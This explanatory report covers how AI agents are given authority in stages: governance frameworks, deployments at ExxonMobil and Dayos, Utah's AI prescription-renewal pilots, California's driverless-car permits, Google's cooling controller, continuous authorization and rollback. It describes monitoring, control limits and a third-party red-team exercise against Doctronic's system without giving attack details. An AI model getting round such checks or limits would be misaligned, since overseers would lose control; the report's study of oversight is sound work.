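| Authorization profile (World Economic Forum) | One agent system in one workflow | Test results, working controls; stable live operation before expansion | No, each organization sets its own by risk tier | Deployment owner and risk owner, others by tier | Scheduled reviews; can be tightened; no fixed expiry |
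| CAGE-1 (Sure) | One agent, at level 0 to 4 | Scenario tests scored in 12 areas | A score of 3 or 4 out of 4 in high-risk areas; no error rate | No approver specified; a record states the decision | Can be restricted; periodic review at level 4 |
| Allowed Autonomy Levels (Zheng and colleagues) | One application, at A1 to A5 | Capability assessment and risk questionnaire | No | The company's existing AI risk review | Can move down as well as up; no fixed expiry |
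| AI-GRACE (Cuneo and colleagues) | A set of permitted actions and limits for one use | Tests of the assembled system, plus legal and policy permission | Set for each use | An accountable decision-maker | Fixed duration; can be narrowed or revoked |
| Security Autonomy Matrix (Zeltser) | Each kind of action in one workflow | The agent's track record | Only in an example of when to withdraw autonomy | Security leader, with an accountable person for each workflow | Expires on a set date; can be withdrawn |
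| System acceptance testing (FINOS) | A whole system, accepted or not | Results against agreed criteria; re-tests of serious faults | Calls for thresholds but gives no figure | Business owner and others, such as the head of risk | Not covered |
| Singapore's framework, Version 1.5 (IMDA) | An agent's tools and permissions, and its freedom to decide | Risk assessment, tests before deployment, monitoring after it | None in the risk factors | People assigned by the organization; human approval for high-stakes steps | Gradual rollout; tighter limits after anomalies |

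CAGE-1 scores the controls around an agent, not the agent's own error rate. A score of 2 means the company has documented a control, 3 means software enforces it while the agent runs, and 4 means the company can also prove afterwards that it worked. In one of Sure's examples, an agent receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must hold it and keep a receipt showing why. The evaluators then add the approval and run the same request again to check that it goes through. This is a good test because it checks for both a control that lets everything through and one that blocks everything.

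### What companies have tried

ExxonMobil has deployed two systems at the levels Zheng and colleagues describe. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It can plan and carry out the whole job, which puts it at C4, but the company runs it at A3, where a person approves consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 reports a year. It is at C3 and only gives advice, which puts it at A2. Its conclusions are hard to check against a known right answer, and a mistake in sizing equipment cannot be undone once the equipment is down the well.

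The two deployments show that a large company could assign the levels and give sensible reasons for them. They don't support the paper's conclusion that the framework is effective in managing risk, because the paper reports no error rates and no agent that moved from one level to another. The paper also describes the data repairs as reversible while warning that a bad one can degrade data silently, and nobody will reverse a repair they don't know is wrong.

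The other working example, a case study in IMDA's framework, comes from Dayos, a company that sells software for automating office work. Before replacing its own system for handling internal IT requests with an agent, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, it diagnoses the problem and waits for an engineer to approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, such as security changes.

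Dayos took 45 days to retire the old system and saves $121,000 a year in licences, but the case study gives no error rate. The company also counts access requests as fully reversible. It can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but by the time of the audit the wrong person may have had two weeks to copy the files.

In both companies, people sorted the work by risk and gave the agent more freedom where mistakes would do less harm, which supports that part of the case for staged authority. Neither account shows an agent earning a higher level of authority through recorded evidence, although AI systems in some other fields have done so. Dayos says only that it will reconsider the forbidden 10 percent as safeguards improve.

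The remaining schemes are still proposals. The World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews with practitioners, but calls its profile an early contribution and expects to revise it. Sure's cases, including their before-and-after scores, are illustrations. Cuneo and colleagues state that nobody has validated their method empirically. Zeltser offers the matrix as a guide and asks for feedback. FINOS calls acceptance testing highly effective but gives no results.

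Singapore may produce better evidence. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported in October that the government was running trials of AI agents and reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous ones. A week later, IMDA announced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

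### Are levels without numbers only labels?

A sceptic could conclude from the table's thresholds column that these schemes contain little to enforce. For example, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from an agent that assists to one with "governed autonomy". It proposes that demonstrated reliability should drive progress between stages, but gives no figure for how reliable the agent has to be. One company could promote an agent that is right 90 percent of the time while another required 99.9 percent, and both could say they had followed the framework.

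The objection is only partly right. A level consists of a description of what the agent may do and a condition for moving up. The description can be precise without a number. If the phishing agent's level requires a person to approve each deletion, an auditor can try to make the agent delete something without approval. The objection does hold for the condition for moving up, and this gap matters most at the step Zeltser singles out, after which an agent's mistakes take effect without anyone checking them first.

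Supporters reply that the condition has to depend on the use, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a person's review costs c dollars per action, a wrong action costs L dollars, and the agent is wrong in a fraction p of cases. Dropping the review saves money when p × L is less than c, so the highest acceptable error rate is c/L. If a review costs $2 and a botched password reset costs $40 in lost time, the company can tolerate errors in 5 percent of cases. If the action is a payment and a wrong one costs $4,000, the limit is 0.05 percent, so no single figure in a general framework could suit both. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every mistake and that the damage has a price, which is not true of a lost medical record.

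An overall error rate can also be the wrong measure. Cuneo and colleagues point out that an average may hide a few unacceptable errors. For their fictional bank, they instead require that service quality not fall below that of the existing service, that customers need fewer interactions, and that the total cost per resolved request not rise. The assistant must also handle every critical test case correctly, such as a wrong payee or a wrong amount. None of these conditions would make sense as a universal standard, but each is specific enough that the assistant could clearly fail it.

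So a general framework can reasonably leave the numbers out, but a company that uses it has no good excuse for doing so. The IEC's standard for process plants doesn't set the pressure at which an alarm should sound, but the specification for each plant does, and the engineers test against it. If the retailer writes only "high accuracy" in section E of its profile, its levels really are just labels. Somebody from outside the project should be able to tell from the criterion and the test results whether the agent passed.

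Even a precise threshold may be too lenient, because the company sets it and can choose one that the agent already meets. The World Economic Forum's separate risk owner offers some protection, though that person usually works for the same company. Strict thresholds are hard to verify, because showing that an error rate is below 0.05 percent takes thousands of checked payments.

A general framework could reasonably set some numbers that depend less on what the agent is used for, such as the maximum length of a trial period. The European grid rules cap this at 24 months for every plant that needs an interim notification. Zeltser, like Cuneo and colleagues, wants an agent's authority to have an end date but leaves the date to the company. A maximum of, say, six months for any first grant of live authority would be somewhat arbitrary, but companies could apply it both to agents that handle refunds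 and to agents that handle phishing messages.

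## Where AI systems have already gained authority in stages

Utah and California have each written stages like these into permissions for AI systems, and Google used them inside its own data centres. In all three cases, nobody ran a similar system without stages for comparison, so a good outcome might have happened without them. California's driverless cars and Google's cooling controller are also narrow systems built for a single job, not general-purpose agents. Utah's system has only one task too, but it is closer to an office agent because it holds a conversation and consults outside records.

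### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, a patient who has run out of refills for a drug, such as one for blood pressure, can request a renewal through an AI health assistant run by the company Doctronic instead of waiting for an appointment. The system checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a database of dispensed medicines. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. If it finds no problems, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The system covers about 190 drugs and may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

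The state had to waive some of its licensing rules to allow this. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft" in the title, the head of that office, the head of the state's licensing division and Doctronic's chief executive signed it in October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

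The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the renewal goes out first and a physician reviews every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases the system escalated.

Many accounts describe a stricter first phase than the signed text does. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, says physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10 percent. The signed text counts 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs may include nobody who takes some of those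 drugs.

Doctronic described the second phase as a review of a 10 percent sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but the agreement requires a review of every case. The company may have been mistaken, or it may have been describing a change, since the office's director can amend the plan in writing.

Utah has since approved other pilots that follow the same pattern. One, by a company called Legion, renews prescriptions only for psychiatric drugs. Another, by Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments.

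| Pilot | Physician approves before issue | Physician reviews after issue | Later review | Agreement with physicians needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10 percent each month | Measured, but with no pass mark |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98 percent, then over 99 percent |
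| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Daily reviews, covering 500 patients | Sample each week | No figure reported |

### What the first phase found

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but not the results it must achieve. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says only that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase 2 begins. Sceptics complain about this kind of threshold because it has no number. The state evidently could have set one, because it did so for Legion. According to a Utah Department of Commerce briefing, Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests.

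Results from Doctronic's first five months came out in May. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. In total, at least one physician approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals.

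Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and the second would also question about 22 of those. If no physician reviewed renewals before they were issued, all 22 would go to the pharmacy, though most might do no harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that no disagreement so far had been rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk" and that the office knew of no serious safety incident.

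Neither 91 nor 97 percent would have met Legion's first pass mark, if the two pilots count agreement in the same way. The 97 percent figure is also generous, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned and so could only raise the rate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation to the medical board offers a better comparison, reporting that reviewers agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. If that finding holds, a physician checked against another physician may not reach a 98 percent pass mark either.

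A more basic limit of agreement as a measure is that the physicians judged each case on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the system and the physician would both miss it and still agree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that a dispensing record omits much of what a full medical record may contain, including kidney tests and notes that a hospital has stopped a drug. The American College of Physicians, a professional association, argued in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use.

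Physicians also thought that 31 percent of the cases the system escalated, or about 87 of every 1,000 requests, had not needed escalating. The office welcomed this caution, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes it as saying of a reduction in escalations, "we aren't rushing to see that happen." Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. But the phases are based on the number of patients, even if the software changes. If the company tuned the system after patient 200, most of the evidence for phase 2 would come from a version no longer in use.

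### The argument with the medical board

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. They wrote that they had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and that a refill is a chance to reassess a patient who might otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for years. The board is only advisory, and the state refused, arguing that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and so the pilot already met the normal standard of care.

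That was a fair answer about the first phase, but it didn't address the board's objection to the later ones. Public comments by members of the medical and pharmacy boards about particular drugs had more effect. In its May memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. It also proposed screening questions before each refill of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and regular physician visits for patients who take them. It wanted Doctronic to delete a clause disclaiming liability for malpractice from its terms of service. The state's later slides list one drug removed, clearer procedures for certain others and updated terms.

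Clinical experts reviewed the drug list before launch and had several medicines removed, but flecainide stayed on it. According to the memorandum, the concern about flecainide came from the boards' public commentary, not from a renewal that a reviewing physician had stopped. The first phase still helped, because a physician reviewed every flecainide renewal while outsiders read the list and complained. An organization that tests an agent in private would get the cases reviewed but would lose the scrutiny from outsiders.

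A third-party team also found possible weaknesses by attacking the system. Reviews of ordinary patients would probably have missed these weaknesses, no matter how many patients were included. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances.

After seven months Doctronic was still in phase 1, so the pilot had not yet shown how the system behaves when its decisions take effect without review. The state also has no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it left most of those measurements for later phases. According to the memorandum, the safety of such renewals in the real world "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because patients who choose the service may differ from those who don't.

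Withholding authority from the AI system can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking medicines as prescribed, and some of them stop taking their medicines because renewing a prescription is a nuisance. It also notes that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record alone. The pilot has no comparison groups. A useful trial would compare hospital visits and missed doses among similar patients who renewed through Doctronic, a pharmacist or a clinic.

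Utah approved more pilots before Doctronic's had finished. In October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three that could eventually run without human review, including one from Nolla Health. Nolla's system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations.

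Nolla Health's system can choose a patient's first treatment, a larger power than Doctronic's authority to renew an old one, yet its first phase covers 100 patients, compared with Doctronic's 250. Low risk is a reasonable excuse for the smaller phase, since an unsuitable acne cream does less damage than an unsuitable heart drug. But Nolla's approval should not be treated as justified by Doctronic's results. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned in JAMA Health Forum of "scope creep", in which a system accepted once can change considerably with less scrutiny than it first received.

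The pilots' authority also depends partly on the federal Food and Drug Administration, which isn't a party to the agreement, because Utah can waive only its own laws. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. If the agency changed its position, the experiment could end regardless of its results.

### Driverless cars in California

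California has permitted self-driving cars in stages for longer, and companies have passed through every stage. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits for testing with a human driver since 2014. In 2018 it added permits for testing without a driver and for deployment, which means offering the cars to the public.

For the first permit, a company needs $5 million of insurance or its equivalent, trained test drivers, and earlier tests under controlled conditions. It must report collisions and, once a year, each time the driver or the system switched the automation off. To remove the driver, the company also needs a communication link to a remote operator and a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the car, and it must certify that the car can handle its intended roads and conditions without a person. For deployment, it submits a summary of its testing and certifies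 that it is satisfied the cars are safe. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the company itself, as it does for a British wind farm. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, gained permission to run driverless cars in San Francisco in stages. California's DMV let it test cars without a driver in 2020. A 2021 deployment permit limited its driverless cars to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., speeds of up to 30 miles per hour, and weather without heavy rain or fog. In 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed paid rides within similar limits. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo, a sister company of Google, charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

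During the earlier stages, city officials recorded dozens of cases in which driverless cars got in the way of fire crews, and the fire department asked the commission not to expand the service. The commission had this evidence but expanded the service anyway. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after a side impact. As it did so, it dragged the woman underneath it about 20 feet. Pulling over is a safety feature and the right response to most minor collisions. Crashes that leave a person under the car are so rare that Cruise's staged driving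 had given the company little chance to learn what the feature would do in one.

The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the commission suspended the company's authority to carry passengers. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so it fell back to an earlier stage. The DMV acted mainly because it found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In its suspension order, the DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video only on 13 October, ten days after meeting with Cruise.

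Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to correct the software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The withdrawal removed the cars from the road quickly, but only after the injury, and it depended on the regulator finding out.

In April 2025 the DMV published a draft revision that added minimum test distances, which the 2018 rules lacked. A company would have to test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles, or a heavy truck for 500,000, at one stage before applying for the next. This would stop a company from applying with almost no experience, but it would not have stopped Cruise, which had announced its millionth driverless mile in February 2023, eight months before the crash.

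Another part of the draft seems more useful because it would let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, speed or weather conditions. The existing rules relied mainly on suspending or revoking a permit. Like a wind farm's limited notification, these restrictions would give officials an option short of a shutdown.

Waymo went through the same permit system as Cruise and fared much better. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million of its driverless miles in four cities with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They found 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. This is good evidence about Waymo's cars but weak evidence about the permit system, because that system also approved Cruise and the study did not compare it with other ways of granting permission.

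Arizona is the closest available comparison for California's staged permits. It asks companies for written certifications and has no similar sequence of permits, so a researcher could in principle compare the two states' crash records. But Arizona's first large driverless service ran in the wide, dry suburbs of Phoenix, which are easier to drive in than San Francisco, and companies choose where to operate partly because of the rules. Arizona also had one of the best-known failures, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe while the safety driver behind the wheel was looking away from the road. California's first stage also relies on safety drivers.

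### Cooling Google's data centres

The pumps, chillers and cooling towers that remove heat from a data centre's servers interact in ways that are hard to optimise by hand. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, reported on a system that predicted how different settings would affect energy use. At this stage it only recommended settings, and the operators decided whether to apply them. The companies said it cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent.

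The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes the next step, in which the system applied its own settings. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effect of many combinations of actions, and picks the one that should use the least energy without breaking the operators' safety constraints. It discards actions if its predictions about them are too uncertain. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen action against the constraints again before carrying it out. Operators can take back control at any time, and if the AI fails or breaks a rule, the plant returns to its ordinary automatic controls.

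Google kept the limits narrower than the equipment could bear, giving up some savings for reliability. The average saving still grew from 12 percent at the start of direct control to about 30 percent some months later, as the system gathered more data.

Google learned from the advice stage that a person who must carry out every suggestion becomes a bottleneck. It is unknown whether the stage also caught dangerous suggestions, because the companies' public accounts do not say how many recommendations operators rejected. They also give no pass mark for the move to direct control. Google built the system, owned the buildings and approved the change, so nobody outside had a reason to demand a rejection count or a pass mark.

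A second project at Google shows that a long advice stage is not always necessary. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic et al., 2018) describes a learning system that controlled the temperature and airflow on a server floor after only a few hours of exploration. The researchers kept the system within safe ranges while it explored, and it then ran the cooling safely and more efficiently than the existing controllers. The two projects controlled different equipment, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the limits may have done more than the months of advice to keep Google's servers cool.

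Cooling is unusually easy to limit in this way because engineers can specify the highest safe temperature, sensors measure it continuously, and the ordinary controls can take over before a server overheats. A physician cannot define a safe prescription renewal as precisely, and Cruise had no written rule for what a car should do when a pedestrian was underneath it.

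## The case for continuous authorization

Utah's permission for Doctronic's prescription system lasts 12 months. Supporters of continuous authorization object to fixed-term permissions. They argue that an agent's authority depends on evidence, so it should shrink as soon as the evidence no longer supports it and can grow again once the evidence does.

Advocates of continuous authorization start from how quickly a test result can go out of date. Suppose a retailer tests its refund agent in October and approves it. In November the supplier replaces the model. An engineer adds a sentence to the agent's instructions, and the agent carries notes from one conversation into the next. After Christmas, returns triple and a gang of fraudsters discovers the agent. Nobody has withdrawn the October approval, but the retailer no longer has good evidence for it. The fraudsters undermined that evidence without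 changing the agent, so even a retailer that recorded every software update would have missed the problem.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind reach a similar view from management theory in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They argue that no single level of oversight suits every task. In their view, fixed checks can work in stable conditions, but when uncertainty is high, people should step in as problems arise.

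### From evidence to authority

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) turns the idea into a design for software that recalculates an agent's authority in four steps whenever something relevant changes. Shajari, an independent researcher, published the paper in November and illustrates the design with an agent that trades shares.

1. **Valid evidence.** The system keeps a register of test results and other evidence, and discards anything that has expired or fails its checks.
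2. **Applicable evidence.** Each remaining result comes with the conditions under which it holds. One of Shajari's examples applies only if the market is normal or moderately unsettled, the price data is no more than 30 seconds old, and the agent still runs the model that was tested. In a crash the result is still valid, as an accurate record of a test in a calm market, but it doesn't apply.
3. **Claims.** Evidence that passes both checks can support claims about the agent and its surroundings. In the trading example, nine claims must hold before the system counts autonomous live trading as safe, among them that the model is sound, the risk controls work and nobody has corrupted the agent's instructions.
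4. **Authority.** A policy converts the supported claims into specific permissions, such as which shares the agent may buy, up to what value, and whether a person must approve.

The agent's owner also sets a ceiling on its authority, which the system cannot exceed however good the evidence becomes. Shajari writes the whole calculation as A = F(ceiling, current state, applicable evidence, claims, policy), where A is the agent's authority at that moment. A company has to write the rules that define F for each kind of work. If those rules are lax, the permissions will be too, even if they are recalculated promptly.

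Some rules bypass the evidence. If the exchange halts trading, for example, the agent loses permission to place orders immediately, whatever its test results.

### An order approved too early

Recalculating authority doesn't help if the agent can still use an old approval. Shajari therefore numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches that number to every approved action.

In the paper's example, the system approves an order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. Before a program removes it, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the current version becomes 42. A program that checked only whether the order had been approved would send it to the broker. Shajari's system compares the two version numbers, rejects the order, and requires a complete new approval under version 42 before the agent can try again. Nobody had edited the policy, which produced a different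 result because the evidence had changed.

The version number goes up whenever authority is expanded or reduced, so version 42 could also have granted more authority than version 41. The order would need a new approval in either case.

Even if the check happens just before the program contacts the broker, authority can still change in the moment before the broker accepts the order. To close this gap, the broker's own system would have to check the version as it accepts the order, and most outside companies have no reason to build that.

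### What the trading tests showed

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In the main test, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself, under a ceiling of $30,000. When Shajari changed the market's label from normal to novel, the agent could no longer trade live and could only propose practice orders of up to $1,000. When the label changed back, the system restored the agent's authority.

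In the other tests, replacing the model reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's colour theme did not. Two policies given the same evidence produced different permissions, one cautious and one that still allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The system also rejected an order approved under version 1 after the authority had moved to version 2, and the simulated broker never received it. This last test follows the same logic as the example with versions 41 and 42, but without the queue.

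These results show that the program follows its rules in one simulated trading domain, but not that it prevents bad trades, because Shajari supplied each change to the system directly and did not test whether a monitor would have detected it. Detection matters more than the speed of the calculation, which took less than four millionths of a second in a separate benchmark. If a market monitor takes ten minutes to detect a crash, the agent keeps trading at its old limit during that time.

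Shajari also specified in advance which evidence in the prototype depended on which conditions. If a dependency had been left out, the system would not have responded when that condition changed. Shajari designed the framework, the program and the tests, has applied for patents in the area, and has not compared the system with other good ways of updating permissions. The paper acknowledges most of these limits.

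### Gradual release and automatic rollback

Software companies already do something simpler on a large scale. When Google's engineers release a new version of a service, they first give it a small share of real traffic and leave the rest on the old version. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guide for engineers, calls the new version's share the canary. The engineers do this even after thorough testing. Some bugs appear only in live use, so Google assumes that every release may contain one (Hilton, 2017, *Reliable releases and rollbacks*).

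Engineers choose a few measures beforehand, such as the share of requests that fail and how long each request takes. If the new version does much worse than the old one, the system pauses the release and sends the traffic back to the old version, or alerts an engineer. If the two are similar, the new version gets more traffic.

Suppose the new version fails 20 percent of the requests it receives. If it receives 5 percent of the traffic, it causes failures in only 1 percent of all requests. The small share limits the damage but also makes the failures hard to see in the overall rate, so Google measures the new and old versions separately. It also compares them over the same hours, because a difference between the new version on Monday and the old one on Sunday could come from a change in the customers rather than the software.

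The method seems to work well for ordinary software, though the figures come from companies that use it. The navigation company Waze estimated that gradual releases prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*, 2019). CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, makes over 80 percent of its service releases this way. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen expect such checks to matter more as AI writes more code.

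A company can apply the same method to agents. Snowflake's product manual *Cortex Agent versioning* describes saving each version of an agent as a snapshot that nobody can alter. A label such as "production" directs requests to one snapshot, and engineers return to an earlier version by moving the label. The retailer could send 5 percent of refund requests to a new version and move the label back if clerks overturned too many of its decisions.

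### What a rollback cannot undo

Moving the label back restores the old agent but doesn't recover the money the new one paid out. Google's 1 percent calculation covers failed requests, which a customer can usually retry, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. An agent that handles 5 percent of the traffic may leak fewer files, but nobody can undo the leak. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email or deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting the email or flagging a database entry for review.

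Harm that shows up late is harder to handle, because the automatic check may never detect it. Suppose the retailer makes 1,000 refunds a day, and a new version of its agent overpays 2 percent of them. In a two-day trial on 5 percent of requests, the agent makes 100 refunds and overpays about two. The bank accepts all the payments, so the software records no errors, and customers rarely complain about getting too much. The retailer then switches all requests to the new version. When the accountants compare refunds with returned goods 28 days later, they find about 560 more overpayments.

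Google advises running a trial for at least as long as the system takes to finish one piece of work. For the retailer, a refund is finished only when the accountants have checked it. If the new version had stayed at 5 percent for the whole 30 days, it would have overpaid about 30 refunds. But waiting a month and then deciding whether to continue is nearly the same as having a gate.

Comparing two versions can also fail because they share records. If the new agent writes wrong notes in customers' files, the old one will read them and start making mistakes too. The comparison then shows no difference, even though both have become worse. For this reason, Google recommends using fixed performance standards in addition to the comparison.

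### How often suppliers replace models

Continuous authorization matters partly because suppliers often replace the models that agents run on. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists eight Claude models retired between January and November 2026. The earliest retirement dates for the company's current models imply that it released five successive versions of Opus between February and September.

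Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, for example, on 29 September 2025, announced its retirement on 30 September 2026, and shut it down on 30 November 2026. An agent that depended on it could therefore run for at most 14 months before it needed a different model, and its owner had two months to find and test one. Requests to a retired model fail instead of passing to its successor. When Anthropic retired two models in June, the automation service Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using them would stop working.

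OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models and three months' notice for specialised variants, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster. For preview models, it may give as little as two weeks. GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November, so customers who kept their acceptance tests there had to move them too.

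Both companies advise customers to test a replacement before switching. But Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. A company that needed that long to repeat acceptance testing would lose the old model well before it finished testing the new one.

### What pinning a version does

A customer can at least avoid being moved to a new model without warning by pinning, which means requesting one exact version by name. For its recent models, Anthropic promises not to change the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the configuration behind an existing name, and any update gets a new name.

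Some shorter names are aliases that the supplier can point at a different model. According to Anthropic, the name "opus" in its coding tool refers to Opus 5.5 on Google's cloud and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's. Customers may not be able to find out which version they have been using. In *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked for a way to see which model a "latest" alias referred to and to pin that model before the alias changed.

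Pinning the model also doesn't necessarily keep the rest of the service the same. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, warns that a provider may change the software that runs a model, store its weights less precisely to save money, or add a safety filter, all under the same model name. The retailer could look for such changes by running the same 50 test requests every morning. Neither those tests nor a version number would reveal a change in its customers.

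### Which changes call for new tests

Repeating every test after every change would be safe but so slow that staff would start to avoid reporting changes. Shajari sorts changes into three classes: those that don't affect what the agent may do, those that affect the basis for an approval but leave the agent's overall authority the same, and those that alter that authority. A change to the dashboard's colour belongs in the first class. Withdrawal of a compliance officer's clearance for one $8,000 order belongs in the second, because the agent may still place other orders of that size.

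The system can assign a change to one of the last two classes only after it has recalculated the agent's authority. A retailer planning its tests has to decide earlier, and can do so by checking which test results depended on what changed. If none did, it needs no new tests. If some did, it repeats those tests, and if nearly all did, it needs full re-acceptance. The table shows a proposed application of this rule to the refund agent.

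| Change | Evidence it weakens | Re-acceptance | Authority in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours on the clerks' dashboard | None | None | Unchanged |
| New sentence in the agent's instructions | Results on how the agent decides | Partial: critical cases and a sample of ordinary ones | Old instructions stay in use |
| New tool, such as one that issues gift cards | Results on what the agent can do and spend | Partial: the tool, its limits and its use alongside other tools | No live use of the tool |
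| New model | Nearly all results on the agent's decisions | Full, with a shorter check of separate controls such as the daily cap | Old model until it retires, then a clerk approves each refund |
| Notes the agent saves as it works | Results from before it had the notes | Partial at set intervals; full if the notes change how it handles most requests | A clerk approves the kinds of request affected |
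| Wave of fraud, or a new country | Results from the earlier customers | Partial: recent cases from the new conditions | Lower refund limit |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong. An engineer might add a sentence asking the agent to be warmer to upset customers, and the agent might then approve more of their refunds. Since nobody can be sure which results depend on which sentence, the retailer should run a short list of critical cases after every change to the agent, including changes that look harmless.

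### Approving changes in advance

A company applying to sell an AI-enabled medical device in the United States can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the changes in it without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and how they could affect the device.

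Suppose a firm sells software that detects strokes on brain scans and expects to retrain it on images from new scanners. In its first application, the firm could describe the retraining, the test images and the lowest acceptable accuracy. Detecting tumours as well would fall outside that plan.

Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) points out that such plans could be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The guidance originally concerned machine learning, but Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the final version covers AI-enabled device software more broadly.

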